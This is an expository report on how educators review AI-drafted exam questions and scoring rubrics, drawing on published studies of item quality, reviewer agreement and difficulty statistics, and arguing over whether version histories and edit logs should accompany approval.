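# Educator review of AI-written exam questions and rubrics, and what version history and edit logs add

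## How AI-written questions and scoring criteria reach an exam

Teachers, universities and testing organisations now use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft exam questions, answers and the criteria for scoring open responses. Usually, an educator reads the draft, edits it where needed and approves it before students see it. Much of the appeal comes from the number of questions that exams require. One year of progress testing in medical education can take 2,400 multiple-choice questions, according to *Using a Hybrid of AI and Template-Based Method in Automatic Item Generation*, and experts have traditionally had to spend time writing and checking each one.

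### What an item and a rubric consist of

An item is one exam question with everything a teacher needs to use it. A multiple-choice item has a stem, which poses the problem, and a set of options. One option is the key, the answer that counts as correct, and the others are distractors, which are wrong. Test writers often base distractors on students' misconceptions and homework mistakes, as the Schreyer Institute's *Guide to Item Analysis* at Penn State notes, so that teachers can learn something even from a wrong choice. Institutions keep their items in an item bank and assemble exams from it.

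In an invented item from a first statistics course, one person in a hundred has a certain disease, and a test comes out positive for 90 percent of people who have it and 9 percent of people who do not. Students are asked for the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease. The options are A, 1 percent; B, 9 percent; C, 90 percent; and D, 91 percent. The answer key lists C, but the correct answer is B. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 891 of the 9,900 without it, so only 90 of the 981 people who test positive, or about 9 percent, have the disease.

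Essays and presentations have no answer key, so the scorer works from a rubric. *Rubrics*, a teaching chapter from Brigham Young University, divides a rubric into criteria (what the scorer looks at), performance levels (how well the student did) and descriptors (what each level looks like for each criterion). A holistic rubric yields one overall score, while an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately and can weight them. The chapter's example, a presentation on the First World War, gives up to 15 points for evaluating the war's causes and up to 5 for the slides. Those weights reflect a judgement about what the task is for, and a rubric can go wrong in its weights as easily as in its wording. For example, if the wording leaves a gap between two neighbouring descriptors, some students' work fits no level.

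### How software drafts them

The older method uses a template with variable slots. *The interactive reading task* gives the simplest case, "X + Y = ?", where a program fills X and Y with digits. It also describes a question about cutting fruit into thirds, where the type of fruit, the number of fruits and the fraction can all vary. Designers call a slot that affects difficulty a "radical" and one that changes only the surface an "incidental". Writing a good template takes skill, but for simple arithmetic the program can compute the answer key along with the question, and a person who has checked the template has already checked much of its output.

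A language model can write questions without a template, working from a prompt (a written request) and usually some attached course material. Templates and prompts are also easy to combine. Burke (2025), in *AI-Assisted Exam Variant Generation*, describes asking ChatGPT for 26 versions of a take-home exam on stock-price volatility, with the markets and crash dates as incidentals and the method of analysis as a radical. Other researchers give the model an existing exam question and ask for parallel ones, which *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* calls the most common way of combining templates and language models. These methods lose the arithmetic template's guarantee of a correct key, because the model produces the key in the same way as it produces the rest of the text.

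Developers have built systems in which a model reviews its own work. In a study of 91 college classes, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini each course's description, syllabus and past homework or exams, and had it write one question at a time. A separate request to the same model labelled each question "good" or "bad", and early examples of both went into later prompts. This continued until there were 20 questions labelled "good". *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a single conversation. After the model drafts a question, a new instruction tells it to act as a hostile reviewer, try a list of specific attacks and output a corrected version. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the attacks include checking whether every accepted answer fits the blank.

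Rubrics can go through a similar loop. In *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026), a model writes a rubric, scores student answers with it, compares its scores with human ones, and uses the errors to improve how it writes rubrics. This requires answers that people have already scored, which a teacher preparing a new exam doesn't have.

### From draft to score

Suppose the statistics item went wrong this way. The model's first draft asked what share of people with the disease test positive. The key, C, was correct, but the stem already contained the answer. The teacher asked for something harder, and the model rewrote the question but didn't change the key.

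Automatic checks come next, and they vary widely in what they can find. *STAIR-AIG* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025), a tool for reviewing AI-written items, computes sentence length, vocabulary variety and reading level to help the reviewer. The disease-test item could pass all of these measures with its wrong key. Isley and colleagues checked keys directly. In a final round, the model made its own judgement of the correct answer, and the system dropped any question where that judgement differed from the key. This kind of check would probably catch our item, since the arithmetic is easy for a current model. It is less clear whether a model's overall verdict on quality is as trustworthy. When Chen and colleagues had AI judges from three other companies re-score a sample of items, the judges' agreement with the original evaluator on accepting or rejecting was weak (a kappa of about 0.13, where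 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

A reviewer who then works the problem before looking at the key will find the fault within a minute. If the key is already marked, nothing looks out of place, because the stem is clear, the four options are tidy, and the marked answer, 90 percent, also appears in the question. Burke's own review caught subtler faults. One question asked about Tesla's volatility "between 2020–2021" without giving exact dates, and a data exercise asked about Airbnb hosts with more than eight apartments in Austin, though a quick look at the dataset showed virtually none.

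Editing can introduce faults as well as repair them. Partly for this reason, the procedure in *Human-Governed Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Assessment Artifacts* (Destefani, Ferreira and Destefani, 2026) sends a changed item back to the appropriate earlier stage. The procedure has seven gates and separates the review of medical content from the review of item-writing because, in its designers' experience, items that passed one kept failing the other. At final approval, an accountable person can reject an item, return it for changes, or approve it for teaching support, a pilot or scored use. An item can be approved for scored use only after someone has reviewed the pilot's results. The procedure grew out of practice in Brazil, and its designers have not tested how well it works.

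A pilot of this kind is also called pretesting. Test takers answer the new item, but it does not count toward their scores. NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) describes the sequence at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which writes assessments for American medical education. Committees of faculty and practising physicians write the questions, staff check the style, the committee meets to review and approve each question, and each is then pretested before it counts. Afterwards, the experts regularly check that the questions are still accurate and current (NBME, 2026). This process offers several more chances to catch a wrong answer key than a quiz does.

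*AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90 ChatGPT drafts yielded 45 items fit to send to the national review board for a Swiss specialty exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. The board's roughly 15 experts knew that some items came from AI but not which ones. They approved 23 of the 45 AI items and 15 of 23 written by human experts. Only 12 of the approved AI items went into the exam because the exam committee had capped the number. The exam also used 94 older items from the bank that had already been reviewed and statistically analysed, but five of these were removed afterwards for factual or formal reasons.

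For a weekly quiz, one teacher may write the prompt, review the questions and approve them within the same half hour. A question generator at the University of Edinburgh shows tutors an AI review marked "Advisory only" and requires their own review before approval or export. Teachers rarely pretest a quiz, and often do not need to, because they can correct a wrong answer key in the next class. By contrast, a licensing exam decides whether people may practise a profession, and the California bar exam of February 2025 already included AI-drafted questions.

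### Difficulty and discrimination

After the exam, students' answers provide evidence about the items. Difficulty is the share of test takers who answer an item correctly, so a high figure means an easy item. In an example from BYU's *Item Statistics and Analysis*, 49 of 62 students get an item right, so its difficulty is 0.79.

Discrimination is the correlation between success on the item and the total score. It runs from −1 to +1, and a positive value means that students who do well overall tend to get this item right. Careful practice leaves the item itself out of the total, since otherwise the item partly correlates with itself. Destefani and colleagues give the formula

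r = ((M₁ − M₀) / S) × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ and M₀ are the mean scores on the rest of the exam for those who got the item right and wrong, S is the standard deviation of those scores, and p is the difficulty.

Suppose ten students take a 21-question quiz that includes the disease-test item.

| Score on the other 20 questions | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
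| Option chosen | C | C | D | C | C | B | B | B | B | B |

With C as the key, four of the ten students earn the point, so the difficulty is 0.40. Those four average 10 on the rest of the quiz, and the other six average 15. S is about 3.46, so discrimination is −0.71. With B as the key and the same student answers, five students earn the point. They average 16, the other five average 10, and discrimination rises to +0.87.

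In real exams, discrimination values seldom exceed 0.50, according to the University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*. The guide rates anything above 0.30 as good and lists a wrong key as one possible explanation for a negative value. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, a study of 159 medical students, three AI-generated questions had negative values and no human-written question did. A confusing stem can also produce a negative value, so these three questions did not necessarily have wrong keys.

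Ten students are far too few for these statistics. BYU cites 100 to 200 as the usual minimum, which most classes never reach. The statistics also reveal a wrong key only if the stronger students choose a different answer. Many people confuse the two probabilities in our item. If nearly the whole class picked C, the item would have a high difficulty index, meaning most students were marked correct, and a discrimination near zero, so it would look like an ordinary easy question.

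Some studies estimate difficulty and discrimination with item response theory, a family of statistical models that place students and items on the same ability scale. In the version that Isley and colleagues used, an item's difficulty is the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of answering correctly, so a higher number means a harder item. Discrimination is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability around that point.

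### What the records hold

A version history contains the saved versions of an item or rubric in order, from the first draft to the one in use. It shows *what changed*. For the disease-test item, it would show a correct first version and a second version with a new question but the old key.

An edit log records who did what, when and, if the system prompts for a reason, why. It would show that the teacher requested a harder question and that nobody altered the answer key afterwards. How much a log needs to contain is disputed, and a log may contain less than people assume. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *audit log* entry covers any chronological record of system activities, while one definition of *audit trail* requires a record sufficient to reconstruct the events from inception to result.

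The final sign-off records only who accepted responsibility for the item and for what use. It would carry the teacher's name, but it cannot show whether the teacher solved the problem first. Destefani and colleagues keep the sign-off separate from the log of AI use, which lists the tool, the nature of the prompt and the name of the accountable reviewer.

Ordinary exam software does not clearly separate these records. Utrecht University's *Question history* page describes an item bank that stores every edit as a new version and also keeps comments and status changes; its sample question went from "Draft" to "Approved" and then to "Needs repair". Moodle, a widely used course platform, also makes a new version at every edit. However, Elon University's *Question Versioning* (2023) explains that the label "Ready" only shows colleagues a question's status, and that users can delete individual versions.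 The remaining history may therefore lack the version that matters.

### Three senses of "reviewable"

People who call AI-written exam material reviewable may mean that it is readable by someone with the right knowledge, that it is checkable against something external, such as a textbook, a dataset or a calculation, or that it is traceable, so that someone can later find out how it reached its current form. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, use the word in roughly the last sense, for automated decisions about people, and tie it to record-keeping and logging. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) goes further and calls for a decision to be legible from one record made at the time, without anyone having to piece it together from several stages.

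An item can have some of these properties without the others. Our item is readable and checkable even if the teacher pasted it into a document and kept no history. A complete history would make it traceable but would not correct the error in option C.

There are three competing positions on what educators should do. The first is that review before use is enough, because a competent educator who reads, edits and approves an item has done what exam quality requires. The second is that review also needs a version history and an edit log, because without them nobody can later tell a careful approval from a careless one. The third and most sceptical is that institutions rely too heavily on approval, because reviewers miss too many faults, or have too much material to review, for their approval to be good evidence that an item is sound.

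## The case that educator review before use is enough

The case that educator review is enough builds on the quality control that exams had long before language models. *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, the e-Assessment Association's response to a European Commission consultation on which AI systems count as high-risk, argues that regulated exams already have trained examiners, moderation, statistical monitoring, audit trails and appeals, whether or not anyone uses AI. The association, a professional body for digital testing, asked the Commission to distinguish software that determines a learner's result from software that only helps the people who write and check exams. A program that drafts questions for a panel to review does not determine anyone's result, so on this view its output can be treated like any other draft.

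Some large testing organisations already work this way. ETS, an American organisation, develops and scores millions of tests a year, and close to 80 percent of its content now starts as an AI draft, according to *Trust as a Product Feature* (Jackson, 2026). Jackson, who heads AI products at ETS, describes the draft as "a candidate that must earn its way into use", which a review committee could also say of a question written by a person.

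The argument is that educator review is enough if AI drafts that pass it turn out about as well as human drafts that pass the same review. Reviewers don't have to be perfect, because human authors write bad questions too and panels have always let some through. If the results are similar, it is hard to see why a school should keep special records for the AI drafts alone.

### What the reviewer has to do

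Microsoft's rubric generator relies on the simplest kind of review. A teacher describes the assignment, and the tool drafts criteria and descriptors that the teacher can adjust. According to Microsoft's *Rubric Generation*, the teacher must review and approve the rubric before students see it, because the tool "can't understand meaning or evaluate accuracy". Microsoft tested with teachers whether the rubrics were relevant and useful, but this does not show how often a teacher notices a bad descriptor. A classroom rubric also rarely goes through a moderation panel or a pretest. Most of the e-Assessment Association's safeguards are missing here, so catching errors depends almost entirely on the teacher's reading.

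The Duolingo English Test, which universities use in admissions, has a much more extensive review process. Duolingo states that people review every item for linguistic quality and cultural sensitivity, and the bank already held more than 25,000 items (Duolingo, 2021). The test's technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), describes the steps. A language model can quickly produce hundreds or thousands of items, and automatic filters remove those with language errors, signs of bias or unacceptable phrases. A subject expert then checks the facts in each remaining item and edits it if necessary, and two or three other people judge whether it is fair to test takers from different backgrounds. They edit or drop the items that fail. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) explains that Duolingo also uses reviewers'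 findings to improve the prompts, the filters and the review guidelines.

However, Duolingo's review software also tracks how long reviewers take, how much they review, how often they agree and how many edits an item receives. It mixes training items into their normal work to check their consistency and give them feedback. The e-Assessment Association's list of existing safeguards also includes audit trails. So the best institutional examples of "review is enough" already include some of the records that supporters of the second position want. Someone who holds the first position could reply that these records help manage a large staff, which a lone teacher doesn't have.

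### What experts did with AI drafts

Several studies have counted experts' decisions on AI drafts. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked 260 questions that GPT-4 wrote for weekly teaching sessions at an American medical centre. Each question had a short clinical case, four options and a justification for the correct answer. The 19 reviewers were 13 qualified specialists, three fellows and three senior residents. Most questions had a single reviewer from the relevant subspecialty, typically the person leading that week's session. Reviewers scored each question's clarity and accuracy from 1 to 5, then kept, edited or discarded it.

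One reviewer noted that the correct answer was not among the options, and another disagreed with the answer key and edited the item to make a different option the best one. The case that educator review is enough relies on educators to catch faults like these.

Kazakhstan's National Testing Center ran a more controlled exercise. In *Generation of Kazakhstan's unified national testing variants using AI*, Abdrasilov, Niyazov and colleagues (2026) started from 120 existing mathematics items in Kazakh. An open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, identified what each item tested, how to solve it and which student error each distractor represented. That model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote variants with new numbers and contexts. A program solved each variant independently and compared its answer with the key. If the two differed, the team regenerated the item or corrected it by hand. After these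 checks, 200 variants went to a panel of six experienced mathematics teachers. Two of them judged each item independently, and a senior specialist helped settle disagreements.

| | Ould Ismail and colleagues | Abdrasilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Weekly teaching | National test |
| Drafts | 260 new questions | 200 variants of existing items |
| Reviewers per item | Mostly one | Two |
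| Accepted unchanged | 108 (41.5%) | 101 (50.5%) |
| Accepted after edits | 86 (33.1%) | 94 (47.0%) |
| Rejected | 66 (25.4%) | 5 (2.5%) |

The Kazakh team also estimates that the time to develop an item fell from 25–30 minutes to 5–7. That is a large saving for a test centre that has to refresh its item bank for five testing periods a year. The experts still changed or rejected about half of the drafts, so supporters of the first position can fairly say that the review doesn't look like rubber-stamping.

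### Why one panel rejected ten times as many

Part of the gap between 2.5 and 25.4 percent comes from the drafts. The Kazakh mathematics items were variants of questions that had already been through the national system, and the program had removed many wrong keys before any teacher saw them, whereas the pathology questions were new. The gap therefore doesn't establish that AI is good at mathematics and poor at pathology.

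Most of the pathology rejections were for reasons other than technical accuracy. Reviewers discarded only 14 of the 66 rejected items for technical errors, and seven of those had no correct answer. They discarded 28 because the difficulty was wrong (17 were too easy) and 19 because the question had the wrong educational focus. On average, the discarded items still scored 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy. Reviewers rejected a quarter of all drafts, but only about 5 percent for technical errors. The full error rate is higher because reviewers fixed some wrong answers by editing.

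The two panels also look much more alike if we combine edits and rejections. The pathology reviewers changed or rejected 58.5 percent of their drafts, and the Kazakh experts 49.5 percent. The panels differed mostly in whether they repaired weak items or rejected them. The pathology study's prompt produced ten questions per session, so a session leader could perhaps drop two and carry on. A testing centre that needs a bigger bank has more reason to repair weak items.

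The effects of subject and reviewer are also hard to separate. Reviewers kept 60 percent of 90 molecular pathology items unchanged, but discarded 41.7 percent of 60 clinical microbiology items. Different people reviewed the different subjects, usually one per item, so a strict microbiologist would produce the same numbers, as Ould Ismail and colleagues warn. They also suggest, plausibly, that molecular pathology has more explicit rules for interpreting results, which may be easier for a model to follow, while microbiology depends more on local conditions and changing patterns of drug resistance.

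*Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to take the warning seriously. In the study, 128 medical students and physicians took a practice exam with 24 AI-generated and 24 human-written questions. The two sets had nearly the same difficulty and discrimination, and test takers could not tell them apart. But when four experts rated 24 items for suitability and teaching quality, they barely agreed. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly and near 0 if their ratings were unrelated, was 0.18 for suitability and 0.07 for teaching quality. With only four raters and 24 items, these estimates are rough, but they are low enough to suggest that whether an item passes review can depend on who reviews it.

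The Kazakh experts agreed far better, with a kappa of 0.78. That figure covers only their first accept-or-reject verdicts, and rejections were rare. If each expert in a pair had rejected about 2.5 percent of the items, a kappa of 0.78 would mean they disagreed on only about two items in 200. The kappa doesn't measure whether they agreed on which items needed editing, which is the more common decision.

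How many items educators approve also depends on the pass mark. *VeriMath* (2026) tests a system that writes mathematics items and checks them automatically. The checker accepted 94 percent of the items, but mathematics educators who did not know which model had written them passed only about 56 percent. Most items were correct and matched the curriculum, but they also needed at least 4 out of 5 for clarity and for matching the intended level, and many fell short. A panel that required only correct, on-topic questions would have passed far more of them.

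This result helps the first position in one respect, because people noticed problems that the software did not. An example published by the Kazakh team shows what such a problem can look like. The original item asks for the sum of the roots of

1/(x − 2) − 1/(x − 1) = 1/6

and the AI variant asks the same about

1/(x − 5) − 1/(x − 2) = 1/3.

Both keys are correct, since the sums are 3 and 7. But the first equation simplifies to x² − 3x − 4 = 0, which a student can factor to get 4 and −1, while the second becomes x² − 7x + 1 = 0, whose roots are (7 ± 3√5)/2. A student who can read the sum from the coefficients will find both equally easy, but one who solves for the roots first will find the variant harder. The automatic check compares answers and would miss this difference, but a mathematics teacher might notice it. Difficulty was the most common reason for revision in the Kazakh study, at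 19.9 percent of items, ahead of wording at 17.5 percent.

### The same board for human and AI items

If reviewers' standards vary this much, the fairest comparison is to have the same people review human and AI drafts without knowing which is which. The Swiss gynaecology and obstetrics exam from the previous section used this method, and real candidates then answered the items that passed review.

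Anschuetz and colleagues report that an initial screening removed half of the 90 GPT-4o drafts before they reached the board. The most common problem was that questions required too little thinking (27 items), followed by structural flaws such as giveaway clues and implausible distractors (24). Twelve had factual errors, irrelevant content or unclear cases, and seven repeated existing content; some items had more than one problem. Eight specialists wrote 25 questions in a workshop and revised them there in small groups. The board then discussed the remaining questions from both sources, and experts who disagreed looked for a revision that everyone could accept. Of the exam's 304 candidates, 166 were at the basic stage, usually after about two years of clinical work, and 138 were at the specialist stage.

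| | AI-generated | New, by experts | From the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 90 | 25 | |
| Sent to the board | 45 | 23 | |
| Approved | 23 | 15 | |
| Used in the exam | 12 | 14 | 94 |
| Removed afterwards | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean share of correct answers | 84.7% | 73.5% | 69.4% |
| Mean discrimination, basic stage | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Mean discrimination, specialist stage | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
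| Items with no working distractor, specialist stage | 6 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 5 of 56 |

The board approved 51 percent of the AI items and 65 percent of the experts' items, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. The gap is much larger when measured from first drafts, with about one in four AI drafts reaching approval, compared with three in five from the experts.

In the exam, the AI items separated stronger from weaker candidates about as well as the other items did, and the reliability of the whole exam hardly changed when the researchers left them out of the calculation. The organisers had to remove only five items, all from the old bank. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that educator review before use is enough, because a competent board reviewed AI drafts as it would review any others and there was no visible harm to the exam.

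The last row of the table, which covers only questions with a single best answer, is less favourable. It counts a distractor as working if at least 5 percent of candidates choose it. More than half of the AI items had no working distractor, meaning that fewer than 5 percent of candidates at the specialist stage chose each of the four wrong answers. This partly repeats the finding about the high share of correct answers, since an item that more than 95 percent of candidates get right cannot have a working distractor. Easy questions can also be useful, because some facts are worth checking even if nearly everyone knows them. But the items had been screened specifically for implausible distractors, and the board had judged whether each was demanding enough, so some items with these faults seem to have passed review. The exam committee had also favoured the items it thought were best, so these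 were not a typical sample of those that passed.

*AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025), a study from Hong Kong, compared 100 questions by ChatGPT-4o with 100 by a panel of 26 specialists, all intended for an emergency-medicine entry exam. Six other specialists reviewed both sets. They knew which was which, because hiding this would have disrupted the normal workflow, so their expectations may have affected how many faults they found in each.

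| Questions with the problem, out of 100 | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 4 |
| Same disease as another question | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong difficulty for the exam | 14 | 1 |
| Not relevant to emergency medicine | 6 | 0 |
| More than one correct answer, or none | 11 | 1 |
| Grammar or spelling error | 0 | 24 |

The gap in factual errors, 6 against 4, is too small to mean much, and the errors in both sets support the claim that human drafts need checking too. It is more worrying that eleven AI questions had no single correct answer, which a reviewer can only discover by working through the options. The human drafts had many small language mistakes. A typo has nothing to do with whether the answer key is right, but it may make a reviewer slow down, and the AI drafts gave reviewers no such cue. Whether clean prose makes reviewers less careful is a separate question about automation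 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong.

After the review, the model revised its questions in response to the comments, the human writers revised theirs, and the reviewers approved both sets. Twenty-four doctors then took the AI set as a mock exam and, three weeks later, the human set as the real one. The AI set was again easier, with an average score of 78 percent against 69, and the two sets were similar in how well they separated stronger from weaker candidates. These results are weak evidence, because the group was small and the doctors had three more weeks to study before the real exam.

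The time sheets recorded 24.5 person-hours for the AI route and 96 for the human route. Almost all of the saving was in writing, which fell from 71 hours to two. Reviewing took 15 hours for the AI questions and 17 for the human ones. The six reviewers together spent an average of nine minutes on each AI question. AI greatly reduced drafting time but left review time roughly the same, so the case that educator review is enough holds up only where someone is willing to keep providing that time.

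The drafts in the pathology, obstetrics and Hong Kong studies came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. A current model would probably make fewer factual errors, so reviewers would have fewer faults to catch, but we would still not know how well they catch the ones that remain.

### Decisions are not detections

The main weakness in this evidence is that most of the figures record only what reviewers decided. Suppose the disease-test item from the previous section, with C still wrongly marked as correct, had been among the pathology drafts. If the reviewer had missed the error, the item would have counted among the 41.5 percent that were ready to use.

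The unchanged acceptance rate is the share of AI drafts that reviewers approve without changes. It differs from the detection rate, which is the share of faulty drafts that they flag or correct. Suppose two teachers each review the same 200 drafts, 20 of which have a wrong answer key. Both approve 100 drafts unchanged and edit the other 100. The first teacher corrects all 20 keys, while the second mostly improves wording and difficulty and corrects only four. Both have an unchanged acceptance rate of 50 percent, but their detection rates are 100 percent and 20 percent. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing which drafts are faulty, for example by planting faults or waiting for students' answers.

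Duolingo (2025) describes a fairness study in which its researchers compared trained reviewers' judgements with a statistical analysis of test results. They wanted to know whether reviewers could spot items that were unusually hard or easy for one group compared with other people at the same level of English. Reviewers found differences by gender more easily than differences by nationality. One writing prompt, about academic preferences, favoured Chinese test takers, and Jacqueline Church, one of the researchers, said that the team would not have flagged it. It's hard to blame the reviewers, since nothing in the wording gave it away and some faults only become visible when people answer the question.

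Figures from Smarter Balanced, which develops school tests used in several American states, give a sense of how much ordinary review leaves to later stages. *Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) analysed 52,759 of the programme's English and mathematics items. The programme had permanently rejected 34 percent of them, 14 percent before field testing (its term for pretesting) and 20 percent after they had reached students. It therefore withdrew almost a quarter of the items that students had been given.

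Not all of these were reviewers' mistakes. Some items had poor statistics that nobody could have predicted from the text, and some had problems unrelated to their content. In the sample where Maeda and Lu looked for reasons, 80 percent of the rejected items had no comment explaining the decision, so the share that a more careful reader could have caught is unknown. The e-Assessment Association could reasonably take these numbers as good news because the later safeguards worked, but that means the exam's soundness depends on those safeguards as well as on review. A teacher who approves a quiz the evening before giving it doesn't have them.

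Even the Swiss team, Anschuetz and colleagues, could not work out how far expert revisions had affected the items' difficulty or their distractors, because the items were revised at several stages and the process did not allow a systematic record of every change. The team suggests that future projects document revisions systematically, which might also show which errors recur in AI drafts.

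## The case that review needs version history and edit logs

People who want version histories and edit logs see the Swiss team's trouble tracing its board's revisions as an example of the basic weakness of a sign-off. A sign-off shows only that someone accepted the item, not what the model produced, what material it worked from or who changed what afterwards. Anyone checking the reviewer's work therefore has to start again from the finished item.

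AI drafts make this harder in one respect, because a human author can often explain why a distractor is there. Von Davier argues in *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) that nobody can fully explain why a language model produced a particular item, but software can log the inputs, the model version, the output, the checks the item passed or failed, and the decision to admit or reject it. Von Davier, who works at Duolingo, proposes a design and illustrates it with invented data, so the paper argues for keeping such records but doesn't test whether logged items turn out better.

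Burke saved the prompts, AI outputs and edits for two take-home exams. One draft asked about retail stock prices in the 30 days after Black Friday. Burke thought some international students might not know the term, and changed the task to use monthly return data for retail stocks in December 2021. Burke believed this removed the cultural reference while still testing the same skill. A colleague who compared the two versions might disagree, because monthly returns for a single month give only one figure per stock, which leaves less to analyse than 30 days of prices. A colleague who saw only the final version could not raise that point. Burke also recommends having colleagues review the process, since an instructor can introduce bias too.

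### What a useful record contains

A record could include almost anything, so the table shows what each field is for by giving one question that nobody could reliably answer without it. The questions are about the disease-test item from the first section, which had C marked as correct when the answer was B.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Which other items did the same model write, in case they have the same fault? |
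| Prompt | Did the teacher ask for a harder question, or did the model change it unasked? |
| Source passage | Did the figure of 90 percent come from the course textbook, or did the model invent it? |
| Raw output | Was the key already wrong in the model's draft, or did a person break it while editing? |
| Automatic flags | Did a program warn about the key before the teacher approved the item? |
| Each edit, with author, time and reason | Who changed the question, did anyone check the key afterwards, and what was the change for? |
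| Approval | Who accepted which version, and was it for a practice quiz or a scored exam? |
| Exam form | Which students answered the item and may need a new score? |
| Later statistics | Did the item's discrimination improve after the correction? |

Some systems already keep much of this information. In *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments*, Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar (2026) propose a certificate for each item that records the model version, prompt, date, bias flags and reviewers' actions. In *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how Duolingo tracks which items pass review unchanged, which pass after editing and, for multi-part items, which parts reviewers edited. Duolingo also tracks each item's difficulty, discrimination and use after release. Records of use help with security as well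 as rescoring. High-stakes tests commonly limit each item to about 20 percent of test sessions, and a programme can't enforce that limit without knowing which sessions included the item.

A flag is more useful if it includes the rule that the item broke. In von Davier's invented example, a model writes an item for an intermediate reading test using an academic abstract, which the test doesn't allow at that level. The item also has no link to any official description of the skill. Software rejects the item before anyone reads it and records both broken rules, along with the version of the rules in force at the time. If the test later allows academic abstracts, a reader of the record can still see why the item failed.

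The reason for an edit is the hardest field to fill, because software can't supply it. Even at Smarter Balanced, most of the rejected items in Maeda and Lu's sample had no recorded reason. Without a recorded reason, a later editor of Burke's exam might well restore Black Friday to make the question livelier.

The fields are most useful together. Suppose a student complains about the disease-test item, and the teacher discovers that the model rewrote the question but kept the old key. With prompts, outputs and keys on file, the teacher can search the item bank for every other item where the question changed and the key didn't. Many of those keys will be correct, but the teacher will have a short list of items to check. Von Davier describes a similar search in which a developer who finds an item unfair to one group of test takers looks for others that entered the bank under the same assumptions.

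Von Davier acknowledges that a complete record doesn't guarantee a sound item. The automatic rules in the example check that an item has exactly one option marked as correct, but not whether that option is the right one.

### Three versions of one item

Suppose a colleague eventually notices the wrong key. The table shows the last three versions of the disease-test item, with new text in bold. The figures in the stem and the four options stay the same.

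| Version | Question | Key | Edit distance from the version before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's harder draft | What is the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease? | C | |
| Teacher's edit | **How likely is it** that someone who tests positive has the disease? | C | 19 |
| Colleague's correction | How likely is it that someone who tests positive has the disease? | **B** | 1 |

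Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Researchers often use it to measure how much people change a draft. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of people editing research abstracts, uses it as the main measure.

The teacher replaced "What is the probability" (23 characters, including spaces) with "How likely is it" (16 characters). The new phrase is seven characters shorter, so the change requires at least seven deletions. The best way to line up the remaining 16 characters keeps four (a space, an "e", an "i" and a "t") and substitutes the other 12, so the distance is 7 + 12 = 19. The colleague's correction substitutes one letter, so its distance is 1.

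By this measure, the teacher made a much bigger change than the colleague. But the teacher changed only the wording, while the colleague changed the answer key. The new key changes the scores of nine of the ten students in the first section's example and turns the item's discrimination from negative to positive. If a department sorted its edits by distance and read only the largest, it would miss the change to the key.

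Reading only the smallest edits wouldn't work either. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial involving chat messages rather than exam questions, tutors' edits of ten characters or fewer mostly removed emojis or adjusted style.

An alternative is to classify edits by what they do to the content. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) does this for audio descriptions, which tell people who can't see the screen what is on it. A model sorted each edit by whether it added, removed or substantially changed information, and even a complete rephrasing counted as minor if the facts stayed the same. Under these rules, the teacher's edit to the disease-test item would be minor and the colleague's would be major.

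Recording which part of an exam item changed, as Duolingo does, would also help, as would requiring a fresh check whenever someone edits the key, an option or a number. This rule would have caught the change from C to B, but it would miss an edit that swapped two phrases so that the question asked how likely someone who has the disease is to test positive. Only the wording would change, but the correct answer would go from 9 percent to 90. A person still has to read both versions and work out the answer to each.

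It is also unclear how often revisions improve items. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, Moore and Diana (2026) reviewed 14 research reports on automated checking and repair and found mixed evidence on revision. They propose judging revisions by their outcomes, which requires keeping the old version and its statistics to compare with the new one.

### Drafts that arrive with something to check

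A record can also help before approval by giving the reviewer more information than the item alone provides. STAIR-AIG, the review tool built by Kim and colleagues, allows a human expert's judgement of an item to be compared with those of several AI models. The tool saves the expert's ratings of the passage, the question, the answer options and the item as a whole, each on a three-point scale, along with any comments and edits.

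In their trial, one expert in critical thinking and four OpenAI models separately rated the same 24 AI-written items. On the 18 multiple-choice items, the expert's overall ratings averaged 2.22 out of 3, and the models' averages ranged from 2.28 to 2.82. The expert gave two of these items the lowest overall rating, meaning they should be discarded, but no model gave any item that rating. The gap was widest for the reading passages in the six fill-in-the-blank items. The expert gave four of the six passages the lowest rating, and no model gave it to any.

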